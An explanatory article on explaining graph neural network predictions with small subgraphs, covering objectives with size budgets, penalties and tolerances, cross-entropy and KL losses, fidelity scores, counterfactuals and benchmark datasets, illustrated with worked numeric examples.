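# Explaining graph neural networks by small subgraphs: performance loss, size limits and relaxed masks

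## How a graph neural network predicts, and what a subgraph explanation is

A graph neural network (GNN) is a machine-learning model whose input is a graph, a set of nodes with edges joining some pairs of them. In a molecule's graph, the nodes are atoms and the edges are bonds; in a citation network, the nodes are papers. A GNN can predict whether a molecule is toxic or what a paper is about, but like other neural networks, it gives no reason for its prediction. One way to explain a prediction is to find an *explanation subgraph*, a small part of the input graph that is enough on its own for the model to predict the same thing. Finding it is an optimisation problem, with a limit on the subgraph's size and a penalty for any performance the model loses when the rest of the graph is removed. *GNNExplainer* (Ying, Bourgeois and colleagues, 2019) set the pattern that many later methods follow.

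### Graphs, features and labels

Each node usually carries a list of numbers, its features. For an atom, the list might encode the element. These lists form the rows of a feature matrix $X$. The adjacency matrix $A$ records the edges. It has a row and a column for every node, with a 1 where an edge joins the two nodes and a 0 everywhere else. A node's degree is the number of edges that touch it. *Graph Neural Networks Applications Across Domains* (Bahi, 2026) gives these definitions and also allows the entries of $A$ to be any non-negative numbers, for graphs whose edges differ in strength. Many explanation methods depend on this, because it lets a GNN run on a graph in which an edge is only partly present.

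*How Powerful are Graph Neural Networks?* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2018) distinguishes two prediction tasks. In node classification, each node has a label, such as the topic of a paper in a citation network, and the model predicts the label from a vector it computes for that node. In graph classification, the whole graph has a label, such as whether a molecule is toxic, and the model trains on many graphs.

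### One layer of message passing

A GNN turns features into predictions by message passing. In a small example, nodes $a$, $b$ and $c$ each have one feature, with values 1, 2 and 4, and edges connect $a$ to $b$ and $b$ to $c$. Each layer of the network applies three functions, which Ying and colleagues call MSG, AGG and UPDATE. MSG computes a message for each pair of neighbours from their current values. AGG combines the messages arriving at each node into one. UPDATE computes the node's new value from this combined message and its previous value.

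In the simplest version, the message is the neighbour's value, the aggregate is a sum, and the update adds that sum to the node's own value. Node $b$ receives 1 from $a$ and 4 from $c$, so it goes from 2 to 2 + 1 + 4 = 7. Nodes $a$ and $c$ each receive 2 from $b$, their only neighbour, so $a$ goes to 1 + 2 = 3 and $c$ goes to 4 + 2 = 6. All three updates use the old values, and a second layer repeats the procedure on the new ones.

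| | $a$ | $b$ | $c$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Features | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| After one layer | 3 | 7 | 6 |
| After two layers | 10 | 16 | 13 |
| After two layers, with the edge $b$–$c$ deleted | 6 | 6 | 4 |

The last row gives a small example of a subgraph explanation. Deleting $b$–$c$ lowers the value at $a$ from 10 to 6. If the model answers "yes" at $a$ whenever the value exceeds 5, the edge $a$–$b$ is enough to preserve the answer and is a fair explanation of it. If the threshold is 8, the edge is not a fair explanation, because the deletion changes the answer to "no".

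In a working GNN, each value is a vector, and the message and update functions contain weights learned from data. *Neural Message Passing for Quantum Chemistry* (2017) fits at least eight earlier models into this scheme and adds a readout function, which combines the node vectors into a single vector for the whole graph. A common readout is a plain sum, which would give 39 in the example after two layers. Graph classification needs a readout, but node classification doesn't because the classifier works directly on the node's final vector.

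### How much each neighbour counts

GNN designs differ in the weight they put on each message. The graph isomorphism network (GIN) of Xu and colleagues adds up the neighbours' vectors with weight 1 and passes the result through a small neural network, written MLP:

$$h_v^{(k)} = \mathrm{MLP}^{(k)}\Big((1+\epsilon^{(k)})\,h_v^{(k-1)} + \sum_{u \in N(v)} h_u^{(k-1)}\Big)$$

Here $h_v^{(k)}$ is the vector at node $v$ after $k$ layers, $N(v)$ is the set of $v$'s neighbours, and $\epsilon$ is a fixed or learned number that adjusts the weight on the node's own vector. The worked example above is a GIN layer with $\epsilon = 0$ and no MLP.

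*Semi-Supervised Classification with Graph Convolutional Networks* (Kipf and Welling, 2016) divides by node degrees instead. Its graph convolutional network (GCN) first adds an edge from every node to itself, then weights the message between nodes $i$ and $j$ by $1/\sqrt{d_i d_j}$, where $d_i$ and $d_j$ are the degrees including the self-edges. In the example, the degrees become 2, 3 and 2. Node $b$'s own value gets weight 1/3 and each neighbour's gets about 0.41, so the layer produces 2.7 at $b$, compared with 7 in the GIN version (again leaving out the learned part).

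Attention models learn the weights. In the design that Veličković, Cucurull and colleagues (2017) introduced in *Graph Attention Networks*, a small network computes a score $e_{ij}$ for each neighbour $j$ of node $i$, and for $i$ itself, from the two nodes' vectors. A softmax then turns the scores into positive weights that sum to 1:

$$\alpha_{ij} = \frac{\exp(e_{ij})}{\sum_{k \in N(i)} \exp(e_{ik})}$$

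with $N(i)$ here including $i$. The result at $b$ is a weighted average. With weights of 0.5 on its own value, 0.3 on $a$'s and 0.2 on $c$'s, it would be 2.1.

These choices matter because any search for an explanation deletes edges, and deleting the same edge has a somewhat different effect in each model. In a GIN, deleting $b$–$c$ removes $c$'s term from the sum at $b$ and leaves $a$'s term unchanged. In a GCN, the degree of $b$ falls from 3 to 2, and the weight on $a$–$b$ rises from 0.41 to 0.5. In the attention model, the softmax redistributes the deleted edge's weight of 0.2 over the remaining weights, which rise from 0.5 and 0.3 to 0.625 and 0.375.

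The weights also limit what a model can learn. Xu and colleagues point out that a sum preserves the number of neighbours, whereas an average preserves only their proportions. If all nodes in a graph have identical features, weights that sum to 1 give every node the same output, whatever the graph's structure.

Ying and colleagues objected to using attention weights, which are numbers attached to edges, as explanations because an edge's weight is the same for every node's prediction. The edge may be essential to the prediction at one node and irrelevant at another.

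### The computation graph

In the example, the value at $a$ after one layer would have been 3 whatever feature $c$ had, because the influence of $c$ reaches $a$ only in the second layer, by way of $b$. Each layer carries information one edge further, so after $L$ layers a node's vector depends only on its $L$-hop neighbourhood, the nodes at most $L$ edges away. This neighbourhood, with the edges that carry messages to the node, is the node's *computation graph*. Ying and colleagues built their method on the observation that the computation graph fully determines the model's prediction at the node. An explainer for a three-layer model can therefore discard everything more than three hops from the node before it begins, however large the graph is. In a GCN, cutting the neighbourhood out and recomputing the degrees can shift the weights a little, because the original degree of a node at the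 border counts edges that lead out of the neighbourhood.

For graph classification, the readout takes in every node, so the computation graph is the entire input. Ying and colleagues expect explanations of node predictions to be small connected subgraphs, because an edge with no path to the target node can't influence its prediction. They don't expect this for predictions about a whole graph, since two separate pieces at opposite ends of a molecule, for example, may both contribute.

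### An explanation in a molecule

The field's standard real-world example is mutagenicity, a chemical's capacity to cause genetic mutations. Laboratories usually check for it with the Ames test, which measures the genetic damage a compound does to bacterial cells, as *Mutagenicity in a Molecule* describes. A GNN trained on these test results predicts the probability that a molecule is a mutagen.

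Suppose the molecule contains an aromatic carbon ring bearing a nitro group, NO₂, which is a nitrogen atom bonded to two oxygens. Chemists regard nitro groups on aromatic rings as toxicophores, substructures that make a compound toxic (*Chemistry-intuitive explanation of graph neural networks for molecular property prediction*). A subgraph explanation of the prediction "mutagenic" might consist of the nitro group alone, or of the nitro group and the ring. It is represented by a copy of $A$ with every 1 outside those bonds changed to 0. The model still outputs "mutagenic" when run on this copy.

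Such an explanation is a claim about the model. The nitro group is a chemically plausible explanation, but it would be wrong if the GNN based its correct prediction on some other feature that happens to occur with nitro groups in the training data.

### Explaining a finished model or building one that explains itself

A *post-hoc explainer* explains a trained GNN without changing it. GNNExplainer and PGExplainer are both post-hoc. Luo, Cheng and colleagues (2020) presented PGExplainer in *Parameterized Explainer for Graph Neural Network*. It takes the trained model's node vectors as input, so the survey *Graph Learning* (2025) is too narrow when it defines post-hoc explainers as working without access to the model's internal parameters.

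In a *self-explainable GNN*, one part of the model picks a subgraph and another predicts from it, and the two are trained together. According to *Transparent Malware Detection With Granular Assembly Flow Explainability via Graph Neural Networks* (2026), the same subgraph is used for both prediction and explanation. Other self-explainable models compare the input with prototypes, which are typical graph patterns. *SoREX* (2025) traces the interest in self-explainable models to a weakness of post-hoc methods. A subgraph cut out of a molecule may be unlike anything in the GNN's training data, which makes the GNN's output on it hard to interpret. Self-explainable models do not help someone who wants to explain an existing trained GNN.

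### Test graphs with known answers

Real graphs don't come with known correct explanations, so researchers build artificial graphs that do. They generate a base graph, attach copies of a small pattern (a *motif*) to it, and use the motif to determine the labels.

| Test set | Base graph | Motif | Task | Size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BA-Shapes | random graph | five-node house | nodes, 4 classes | 1 graph, 700 nodes |
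| Tree-Cycles | binary tree | six-node cycle | nodes, 2 classes | 1 graph, 871 nodes |
| Tree-Grid | binary tree | 3-by-3 grid | nodes, 2 classes | 1 graph, 1,231 nodes |
| BA-2Motifs | random graph | house or five-node cycle | graphs, 2 classes | 1,000 graphs, 25 nodes each |
| MUTAG | none (real molecules) | NO₂ and NH₂ groups | graphs, 2 classes | 4,337 graphs, about 30 nodes each |

Ying and colleagues built the three node-classification sets. "BA" stands for Barabási–Albert, a method of growing random graphs where new nodes tend to link to nodes that already have many edges. BA-Shapes starts with a BA graph of 300 nodes, attaches 80 "houses", each a square with a triangular roof, and then adds random edges as noise (70 of them, according to *GCExplainer* (2021)). The model must classify each node as the top, middle or bottom of a house, or as outside any house. In Tree-Cycles and Tree-Grid,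 it only has to distinguish motif nodes from tree nodes. A three-layer GNN, the depth Luo and colleagues used, reaches just far enough to cover a whole cycle, since the farthest node on a six-node cycle is three hops away.

Luo and colleagues built BA-2Motifs by attaching a house to half of the graphs and a five-node cycle to the other half. Published descriptions of these datasets are sometimes inconsistent. The text of their paper gives 800 graphs for BA-2Motifs, but its own statistics give 1,000, the number still used in *Relevant Walk Search for Explaining Graph Neural Networks* (2026). The text also gives 80 cycles for Tree-Cycles, but the reported total of 871 nodes fits 60 six-node cycles added to a binary tree of depth eight, which has 511 nodes. With 80 cycles, the total would be 991. Edge counts also differ between papers. Luo and colleagues report about 62 edges per MUTAG molecule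 and *NICE* (2026) reports about 31, evidently because Luo and colleagues count each bond once in each direction.

A planted motif makes an explainer easy to score. Luo and colleagues, following Ying and colleagues, count the edges inside the motif as correct and all others as incorrect. They then use the AUC to measure how well the explainer's importance scores separate the two groups. The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen motif edge scores higher than a randomly chosen edge outside the motif. It is 1 for perfect separation and 0.5 for guessing.

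Planting a motif guarantees that it determines the label, but not that the trained model uses the whole motif or uses it as its designers intended. Yuan, Yu and colleagues (2020), in *Explainability in Graph Neural Networks*, therefore call motifs only "reasonable approximations" of the true explanations. On BA-2Motifs, for example, the three-layer GIN in *Relevant Walk Search for Explaining Graph Neural Networks* classifies all of its test graphs correctly, so it must have found something that separates the classes. But a house is a five-node cycle with one extra edge across it, so a model could get every graph right by detecting that edge, or by detecting houses and assigning everything else to the other class. An explainer that reported this accurately would get a lower score for missing the rest of the motif.

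The correct explanations for molecules are even less reliable, because nobody planted them in the data. Ying and colleagues counted carbon rings, NO₂ and NH₂ as the correct explanation in MUTAG. Luo and colleagues dropped the rings, which occur in both mutagens and non-mutagens, and scored explainers only on the mutagenic molecules, since the others contain no explicit motif. *Learning and Evaluating Graph Neural Network Explanations* (2022) also drops NH₂, because its presence correlates very weakly with the class, and leaves a benzene ring with NO₂ as the only discriminative motif. *Global Concept Explanations for Graphs by Contrastive Learning* (2024) instead cites chemical literature in which many more structures account for mutagenicity. An explainer's score on MUTAG therefore depends on which of these lists the experimenter uses.

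The name "MUTAG" is also ambiguous. Some papers use it for the 4,337 molecules that others call Mutagenicity, and some, including *RelEx* (2020), use it for an older set of 188 compounds. All 188 are nitro compounds, so the presence of a nitro group does not distinguish the two classes in that set.

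## The objective: losing as little performance as possible within a size limit

An explainer has to choose one subgraph out of a great many, so it needs a rule for comparing them. Wang, Yao and colleagues (2022), in *Faithful Explanations for Deep Graph Models*, gave several existing methods a common form with two parts that the user chooses. The performance loss, $L$, is a number for how much worse the model does, or how far its output moves, when it sees only the subgraph. The size function assigns each subgraph a size. Given an input graph $G$, a trained model $f$ and a target output $Y$, usually the model's own prediction on $G$, the task is to find the subgraph $G_S$ that solves

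$$\min_{G_S \subseteq G} L\big(Y; f(G_S)\big) \quad \text{subject to} \quad |G_S| \le B$$

Here $|G_S|$ is the size of the subgraph, for example its number of edges, and $B$ is the budget, the largest size allowed.

The objective needs both the loss and the size limit to rule out useless answers. Minimizing size alone would select the empty graph, while minimizing the loss alone would select the whole graph, since keeping everything loses no performance. *RISE* (Qu, Gao and colleagues, 2025) describes the size budget as a way "to avoid trivial solutions". With some losses, a subgraph can score slightly better than the whole graph by leaving out edges that count against the prediction. Minimizing the loss alone would then select the graph without those edges, which may still be far too large to explain anything.

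To represent the choice of a subgraph, *Learning to Explain Solutions of Optimal Control Problems* (2026) gives every edge a binary variable, which is 1 if the explanation includes the edge and 0 if not. It does the same for every feature of every node. The edge variables together form a *hard mask*. As Luo and colleagues point out, a graph with $M$ edges has $2^M$ possible hard masks. A MUTAG molecule with 31 bonds has more than two billion, so trying them all is rarely practical.

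### A penalty or a tolerance instead of a budget

Two related problems use the same ingredients. The penalised form has no budget and instead adds a price $\lambda$ for every edge:

$$\min_{G_S \subseteq G} L\big(Y; f(G_S)\big) + \lambda\,|G_S|$$

Su, Duta and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Hypergraph Neural Networks*, use a size penalty for hypergraphs, whose edges can join more than two nodes. The penalty is convenient because it leaves a single function to minimise. Ying and colleagues state their problem with a size limit, but in practice they also add a size penalty to the function they minimise.

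The tolerance form turns the problem around. It fixes the largest acceptable loss, $\tau$, and looks for the smallest subgraph that stays within it:

$$\min_{G_S \subseteq G} |G_S| \quad \text{subject to} \quad L\big(Y; f(G_S)\big) \le \tau$$

*Interpreting Graph Neural Networks for NLP with Differentiable Edge Masking* (Schlichtkrull, De Cao and Titov, 2020) introduces GraphMask, which starts from the objective of finding the fewest edges that keep the model's output within a set distance of the original. It allows some distance because removing edges nearly always shifts a continuous output a little. *GNNX-BENCH* (Kosan, Verma and colleagues, 2023) defines a *factual explanation* as the smallest subgraph on which the model predicts the same class as before. This objective has the same form, but its loss registers only a change of class.

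One can also limit both size and loss, without minimising either. *PAC Learnability under Explanation-Preserving Graph Perturbations* (Zheng, Shirani and colleagues, 2024) defines an $(s, \kappa)$-explainer as one whose explanations have at most $s$ edges on average and leave at most $\kappa$ of information about the label in the rest of the graph. Such an explainer may not exist for a given classification problem.

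A size budget suits a chemist who can inspect only ten bonds, but it returns a subgraph even if every subgraph of the permitted size changes the model's prediction. A tolerance on performance loss suits someone who needs the prediction preserved, but the subgraph it returns may include most of the graph.

### Four edges, sixteen subgraphs

Suppose a two-layer GNN answers "yes" or "no" about a target node whose computation graph has four edges. Edges $a$ and $b$ form a two-hop path to a node with strong evidence for "yes", and the evidence reaches the target only if both edges are present. Edge $c$ leads to a neighbour with weak evidence for "yes", and edge $d$ carries nothing. Writing 1 for an edge that stays and 0 for one that goes, the model's logit (its raw score before conversion to a probability) is

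$$z = -2 + 5\,a\,b + c$$

The probability of "yes" is $p = 1/(1+e^{-z})$. On the whole graph, $z = 4$ and $p = 0.982$, so the model predicts "yes". A natural loss is the negative logarithm of the probability of this label, $-\log p = \log(1+e^{-z})$. The sixteen subgraphs produce only four different values:

| Subgraphs | $z$ | Probability of "yes" | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| none, $a$, $b$, $d$, $ad$, $bd$ | −2 | 0.119 | 2.127 |
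| $c$, $ac$, $bc$, $cd$, $acd$, $bcd$ | −1 | 0.269 | 1.313 |
| $ab$, $abd$ | 3 | 0.953 | 0.049 |
| $abc$, $abcd$ | 4 | 0.982 | 0.018 |

The lowest loss is 2.127 with no edges, 1.313 with one ($c$), 0.049 with two ($a$ and $b$) and 0.018 with three ($a$, $b$ and $c$). Adding the fourth edge, $d$, does not change the loss. With a limit of two edges, the explanation is the path $\{a, b\}$, as one would hope. With a limit of one, it is $\{c\}$, on which the model outputs "no".

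The best single edge is not part of the best pair, so a greedy search that adds one edge at a time misses that pair. It first takes $c$, the only edge that reduces the loss by itself. Adding $a$, $b$ or $d$ then makes no difference, so its two-edge subgraph has a loss of 1.313 whichever it picks, while the best pair has a loss of 0.049. Deleting edges one at a time from the whole graph works better here. It removes $d$, then $c$, which gives the best subgraphs of sizes 3 and 2. At size 1 it keeps $a$ or $b$, with a loss of 2.127, instead of $c$.

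Any method that ranks the edges once and keeps the top few has the same limitation, because its two-edge answer always contains its one-edge answer. Kosan and colleagues used such rankings to compare explainers at different explanation sizes, taking each method's highest-scoring edges.

Edges that matter only jointly are fairly common in practice. Ying and colleagues describe an edge that is important only if another path closes a cycle with it, so a sum of individual contributions cannot represent their joint effect. *Towards Faithful Graph Explanations with Synergistic Edge Effects via Granular Balls* (2026) therefore groups the graph into substructures and scores each one as a unit. If a substructure contributes more than the average for the whole graph, the method treats this as a sign of synergy among its edges.

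### How a penalty can skip a size

The penalised form does not return $\{c\}$ for any value of $\lambda$. The table below shows the lowest loss at each size plus the size penalty, for three values of $\lambda$.

| Size | Best subgraph | Loss | With $\lambda = 0.01$ | With $\lambda = 0.5$ | With $\lambda = 1.1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | 2.127 | 2.127 | 2.127 | **2.127** |
| 1 | $c$ | 1.313 | 1.323 | 1.813 | 2.413 |
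| 2 | $ab$ | 0.049 | 0.069 | **1.049** | 2.249 |
| 3 | $abc$ | 0.018 | **0.048** | 1.518 | 3.318 |

No value of $\lambda$ gives $\{c\}$ the lowest total. Its total is lower than the empty graph's only if $\lambda$ is below about 0.81, and lower than that of $\{a, b\}$ only if $\lambda$ is above about 1.26. The pair $\{a, b\}$ has the lowest total for every $\lambda$ from about 0.03 to 1.04. Below that range, adding $c$ as a third edge lowers the total, and above it the empty graph has the lowest total.

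On a plot of loss against size, the straight line from the empty graph to $\{a, b\}$ passes through a loss of 1.088 at size 1. Because $\{c\}$ lies above this line, no fixed weighted sum of loss and size selects it. Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, explain that such a sum can reach only the points on the curve's convex envelope, the shape of a string pulled tight underneath it. Their example is to minimise $\cos x$ between 0 and $\pi/2$ while keeping $\sin x$ below some level. The right answer lies inside the interval, but every penalty coefficient leads to one of its ends. A hard limit can reach every best trade-off.

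In the four-edge example, missing $\{c\}$ does little harm, since the model answers "no" on it. In a larger graph, the skipped subgraph may be a good explanation. Suppose the lowest losses at sizes 5, 6 and 7 were 0.60, 0.50 and 0.05. The model would answer "yes" at all three sizes, because a loss below 0.693 means the probability of "yes" is above one half. But no $\lambda$ would select size 6, because $\lambda$ would have to be below 0.10 for size 6 to beat size 5 and above 0.45 for it to beat size 7.

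The penalty also has to be tuned, because $\lambda$ sets how much a reduction in size counts against an increase in loss and doesn't directly determine the size. In an example from Ramirez and colleagues, at least half of a neural network's parameters had to be zero, and finding a suitable coefficient took seven complete training runs. They recommend methods that use the limit directly, such as one that raises $\lambda$ while the solution exceeds the limit and lowers it when the solution is below the limit. This removes the tuning, but it would not recover $\{c\}$ if the search found the exact minimum for each $\lambda$. With a size limit of 1, $\lambda$ would stay near 1.04, where the empty graph and $\{a, b\}$ tie, and the search would alternate between the two.

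Some methods combine a hard budget with a weighted sum. Verma, Deshmukh and Dasgupta (2026), in *Controllable GNN Explanations via Multi-Metric Preference Selection*, cap the number of edges and let the user weight three other aims: preserving the model's behaviour, containing familiar patterns, and staying stable when the input changes slightly. The cap sets the size limit directly, but they acknowledge that some trade-offs among the other three aims can't be reached with any choice of weights.

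### From mutual information to cross-entropy

The loss in the example, $-\log p$, is the one that GNNExplainer minimises, although Ying and colleagues start from a different quantity. They look for the subgraph that has the most *mutual information* with the prediction, which Bahi calls the dominant formulation. Mutual information measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. Leaving out node features, the objective is

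$$\max_{G_S}\; MI(Y, G_S) = H(Y) - H(Y \mid G = G_S)$$

where $H$ is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. It is zero if one label is certain and largest if all labels are equally likely.

The first step of the derivation drops $H(Y)$. The trained model is fixed, so this term is the same for every subgraph and can't affect which one is best. Maximising the mutual information therefore means minimising the conditional entropy,

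$$H(Y \mid G = G_S) = -\sum_{k} P(k \mid G_S)\,\log P(k \mid G_S)$$

where $k$ runs over the labels and $P(k \mid G_S)$ is the model's probability for label $k$ when it sees only the subgraph. Luo and colleagues make the same reduction for PGExplainer.

For a single fixed subgraph, the difference $H(Y) - H(Y \mid G = G_S)$ isn't strictly mutual information, which is an average over many cases and is never negative. *Explaining GNN Explanations with Edge Gradients* (2025) defines $H(Y)$ as the entropy of the model's original prediction. With this definition, $H(Y)$ is 0.090 in the four-edge example and the conditional entropy for $\{a, b\}$ is 0.191, so the "mutual information" is −0.101. This doesn't affect which subgraph is chosen, because $H(Y)$ is the same for every subgraph.

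The second step replaces the entropy with the cross-entropy on one chosen label $y$:

$$-\sum_{k} \mathbf{1}[y = k]\,\log P(k \mid G_S) = -\log P(y \mid G_S)$$

This step changes the problem, because entropy measures how confident the model's prediction is, whichever class it favors, while cross-entropy measures how much probability the model gives to $y$. In the example, the model's entropy is 0.365 on the empty graph and 0.582 on $\{c\}$. If entropy were the loss, the best single edge would be $a$, $b$ or $d$, each of which leaves the entropy at 0.365. The model's prediction is more confident on these edges than on $c$, but the prediction is "no". A subgraph on which the model gave "no" a probability of 99% would have an entropy of 0.056, lower than that of the whole graph, and a cross-entropy of 4.605, higher than any in the table.

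Ying and colleagues write that the subgraph with the lowest entropy in effect maximises the probability of the predicted label. With two classes, this is true as long as the predicted label remains the more likely one. Ying and colleagues introduce cross-entropy for users who want to know why the model predicts a certain label, which is what most people use an explainer to find out.

Later papers give two accounts of the substitution. *MixupExplainer* (2023) describes cross-entropy as a widely adopted approximation, used because the entropy of the label given the explanation is intractable. Huang, Shirani and Luo (2023), in *Factorized Explainer for Graph Neural Networks*, argue that it also repairs a flaw in the original objective. The entropy measures how well the label could be guessed from the explanation by any means, so an explainer that works on a whole population of graphs can achieve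 a perfect score by using its explanations as a code for the labels. It might return a carbon–carbon bond for every mutagenic molecule and a carbon–hydrogen bond for every harmless one. Anyone who knew the code could then read off the label, but the bonds would have nothing to do with the reason for it.

Huang and colleagues prove that an optimal explainer of this empty kind exists for a large class of tasks, including every task in which the graph fully determines the label. The cross-entropy loss prevents the explainer from using such a code because it is computed from the explained model's output on the subgraph. A carbon–carbon bond scores well only if the model predicts "mutagenic" from that bond alone. GNNExplainer and PGExplainer already used this loss, so the argument supports that choice more than the reason their papers gave for it.

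### Which output the subgraph should match

Cross-entropy needs a label, and papers differ on whether it should be the model's prediction or the true label. The two are the same when the model is right. In the four-edge example, suppose the true label is "no", so the model's "yes" is a mistake. With the true label, the loss becomes $\log(1+e^{z})$, which is 0.127 for the empty graph, 3.049 for $\{a, b\}$ and 4.018 for the whole graph. The best explanation is then the empty graph at any budget. It shows what the model would have to ignore to be right, but it doesn't explain why the model predicted "yes". In a footnote, Ying and colleagues use the predicted label to ask why the model made its prediction, and the true label to ask how to make it predict a desired class.

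Another option is to compare the two outputs in full. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one probability distribution is from another:

$$D_{KL}\big(f(G)\,\|\,f(G_S)\big) = \sum_k P(k \mid G)\,\log\frac{P(k \mid G)}{P(k \mid G_S)}$$

It is zero only if the subgraph reproduces all the class probabilities. The measure is not symmetric, and methods differ in the order they use. Schlichtkrull and colleagues put the full graph's output first, as above, and Su and colleagues put the subgraph's first. For $\{a, b\}$ the two orders give 0.012 and 0.017, but for $\{c\}$ they give 1.205 and 2.360. The last value is much larger because the model gives "no" a probability of 73% on $\{c\}$ but less than 2% on the whole graph. *Multi-objective Explanations of GNN Predictions* (2021) avoids the choice by using a symmetric version, together with a limit on the number of nodes.

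KL divergence with the full output as its first argument nearly agrees with cross-entropy when the model is almost certain, but the two disagree when some edges count against the prediction. Suppose the example had a fifth edge, $e$, that lowered the logit by 2. On the whole graph, $z$ would be 2 and the probability of "yes" 0.881. On $\{a, b, c\}$, the probability would be 0.982. The cross-entropy would fall from 0.127 to 0.018, so $\{a, b, c\}$ would score better than the whole graph even without a size limit. The KL divergence would rise from zero to 0.130, because the subgraph makes the model more confident than it is on the whole graph.

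*Explaining GNN Explanations with Edge Gradients* proves a general version of this for a one-layer model, where GNNExplainer's objective is lowest when the subgraph contains exactly the edges that contribute positively to the prediction. Wang and colleagues regard this as a fault. They argue that a faithful subgraph should leave the model's output unchanged, whereas GNNExplainer's loss pushes the probability up regardless of its starting value.

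There are three ways to treat a rise in confidence, and they give different values for $\{a, b, c\}$ in the five-edge example:

- A signed loss, $P(y \mid G) - P(y \mid G_S)$, rewards the rise, with a value of −0.101.
- A one-sided loss, $\max\big(0,\; P(y \mid G) - P(y \mid G_S)\big)$, ignores it, with a value of 0.
- A two-sided loss, $\big|P(y \mid G) - P(y \mid G_S)\big|$, penalises it as much as an equal fall, with a value of 0.101.

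*View-based Explanations for Graph Neural Networks* (2024) treats negative losses as desirable because they indicate an even stronger prediction. This makes sense if the user wants to see the evidence for a label, but it is misleading if the user wants to know how the model weighs all the evidence. If the model gives a label 60% probability on the full graph and 99% on the subgraph, the explanation makes the prediction look much more certain than it is. Losses of opposite sign also cancel when averaged over a test set. A rise of 0.1 on one graph and a fall of 0.1 on another average to zero, although neither subgraph reproduces the model's output.

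Some GNNs predict numbers rather than classes, so they have no class confidence to raise or lower. Qu and colleagues, for example, explain models that predict numerical properties of molecules. *Rethinking Explaining Graph Neural Networks via Non-parametric Subgraph Matching* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2023) allows the loss to be either cross-entropy or squared error. Squared error penalizes a subgraph equally whether the model's prediction on it is a given amount above or below the original prediction.

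### Sufficiency and necessity

Every loss so far depends on the model's output on the subgraph alone. A subgraph is *sufficient* if it preserves the prediction by itself, and *necessary* if removing it from the graph changes the prediction. Kosan and colleagues measure sufficiency as the percentage of test graphs on which the model predicts the same class from the explanation, and necessity as the percentage on which its prediction changes when the explanation is removed.

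Two fidelity scores measure the same properties with probabilities. For a prediction $y$,

$$\text{Fid}^- = P(y \mid G) - P(y \mid G_S), \qquad \text{Fid}^+ = P(y \mid G) - P(y \mid G \setminus G_S)$$

where $G \setminus G_S$ is the graph that remains after removing the explanation. A good explanation has a low Fid− and a high Fid+. As *ACGAN-GNNExplainer* (2023) puts it, Fid− assesses sufficiency and Fid+ necessity. Yuan and colleagues also define versions that count only changes in the predicted class, and note that the probability version is more sensitive. Here are the scores for some subgraphs of the four-edge example:

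| Subgraph | "Yes" on the subgraph alone | "Yes" after removing it | Fid− | Fid+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $a$ | 0.119 | 0.269 | 0.863 | 0.713 |
| $c$ | 0.269 | 0.953 | 0.713 | 0.029 |
| $ab$ | 0.953 | 0.269 | 0.029 | 0.713 |
| $ac$ | 0.269 | 0.119 | 0.713 | 0.863 |
| $abc$ | 0.982 | 0.119 | 0.000 | 0.863 |

The pair $\{a, b\}$ does well on both scores, with a Fid− of 0.029 and a Fid+ of 0.713. Edge $a$ alone has the same Fid+, because cutting the path at one point does as much damage as removing all of it. But $a$ is useless by itself, so it is necessary but not sufficient.

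GNNExplainer's objective covers only sufficiency, as *On the Probability of Necessity and Sufficiency of Explaining Graph Neural Networks* (2022) observes. Wu and colleagues describe a second line of work with the opposite aim, which looks for the subgraph whose removal leaves the least information about the prediction in the rest of the graph. With a limit of two edges, the two aims lead to different explanations. The path $\{a, b\}$ has the lowest Fid−. The sets $\{a, c\}$ and $\{b, c\}$ tie for the highest Fid+, because two deletions do the most damage when one cuts the path and the other removes the weak evidence. Given only $\{a, c\}$, the model outputs "no".

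Some methods therefore combine the scores. *EiG-Search* (2024) chooses the size of each explanation by the difference Fid+ minus Fid−, and proves that some size maximises it. In the example, the difference is 0.684 for $\{a, b\}$ and 0.863 for $\{a, b, c\}$, so this rule would add the weak edge $c$. Verma and colleagues take a harmonic mean, which is low whenever either part is low. It is 0.83 for $\{a, b\}$ and 0.24 for $\{a\}$.

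Definitions differ between papers, so readers need to check them before comparing results. Verma and colleagues define Fid− as one minus the absolute change in probability, so a higher score is better. Under their definition, $\{a, b\}$ would have a Fid− of 0.971, which would be very poor under the usual one. Both scores also depend on the model's output for a graph with pieces missing, and researchers disagree about how far to trust that output.

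### The smallest change that flips the prediction

A *counterfactual explanation* describes how the input would have to differ for the model to answer differently. Kosan and colleagues write the objective as

$$\min_{G'}\; \text{dist}(G, G') \quad \text{subject to} \quad f(G') \neq f(G)$$

where $G'$ is an altered graph and the distance is typically the number of changed edges. In the four-edge example, deleting $a$ is enough to turn the answer into "no", and so is deleting $b$. Deleting $c$ or $d$ is not. The counterfactual explanation therefore has one edge and the factual explanation has two.

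In a model where adding an edge never weakens the prediction, any set of deletions that flips the prediction must include at least one edge from every sufficient subgraph. Otherwise, some sufficient subgraph would remain intact and the prediction would stay the same. For example, if a molecule has two nitro groups and either is enough for the model to predict "mutagenic", one group is a small factual explanation. The counterfactual explanation is larger because the deletions have to break both groups.

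*CF-GNNExplainer* (Lucic, ter Hoeve and colleagues, 2021) searches for the fewest edge deletions that change a prediction. On three standard test sets, it found such deletions for most of the predictions tested, removing fewer than three edges on average. *Beyond Edge Deletion* (2026) also alters node features. It replaces the hard requirement that the prediction must change with a weighted sum, $L_{pred} + \beta L_{dist}$, in which $L_{pred}$ penalises an unchanged prediction and $L_{dist}$ penalises distance from the original graph. The weight $\beta$ works like $\lambda$ in the penalised form, and a poor choice can produce a nearby graph with the same prediction.

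Some small changes to a graph are impossible in practice. Deleting a bond may leave an invalid molecule, and Kosan and colleagues found that the counterfactual explainers they tested often proposed invalid changes of this kind. This matters most if the user wants to act on the explanation, for instance by making a safer compound.

"Smallest" can also mean either that a set has the fewest possible changes or that no smaller part of it would be enough. *ATEX-CF* (2026) uses the second meaning and requires a set of edge changes that flips the prediction, although no smaller part of it does. Such a set need not have the fewest changes. Suppose deleting edge A flips a prediction, and so does deleting edges B and C together, but deleting only B or only C does not. Then the pair B and C meets the condition, even though deleting A alone would be enough.

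Counterfactuals can also tie under the objective, as deleting $a$ and deleting $b$ do here. *ATEX-CF* breaks ties by a fixed rule, such as taking the set that comes first alphabetically. The choice is arbitrary, and a reader who sees only $a$ might conclude that $b$ doesn't matter.

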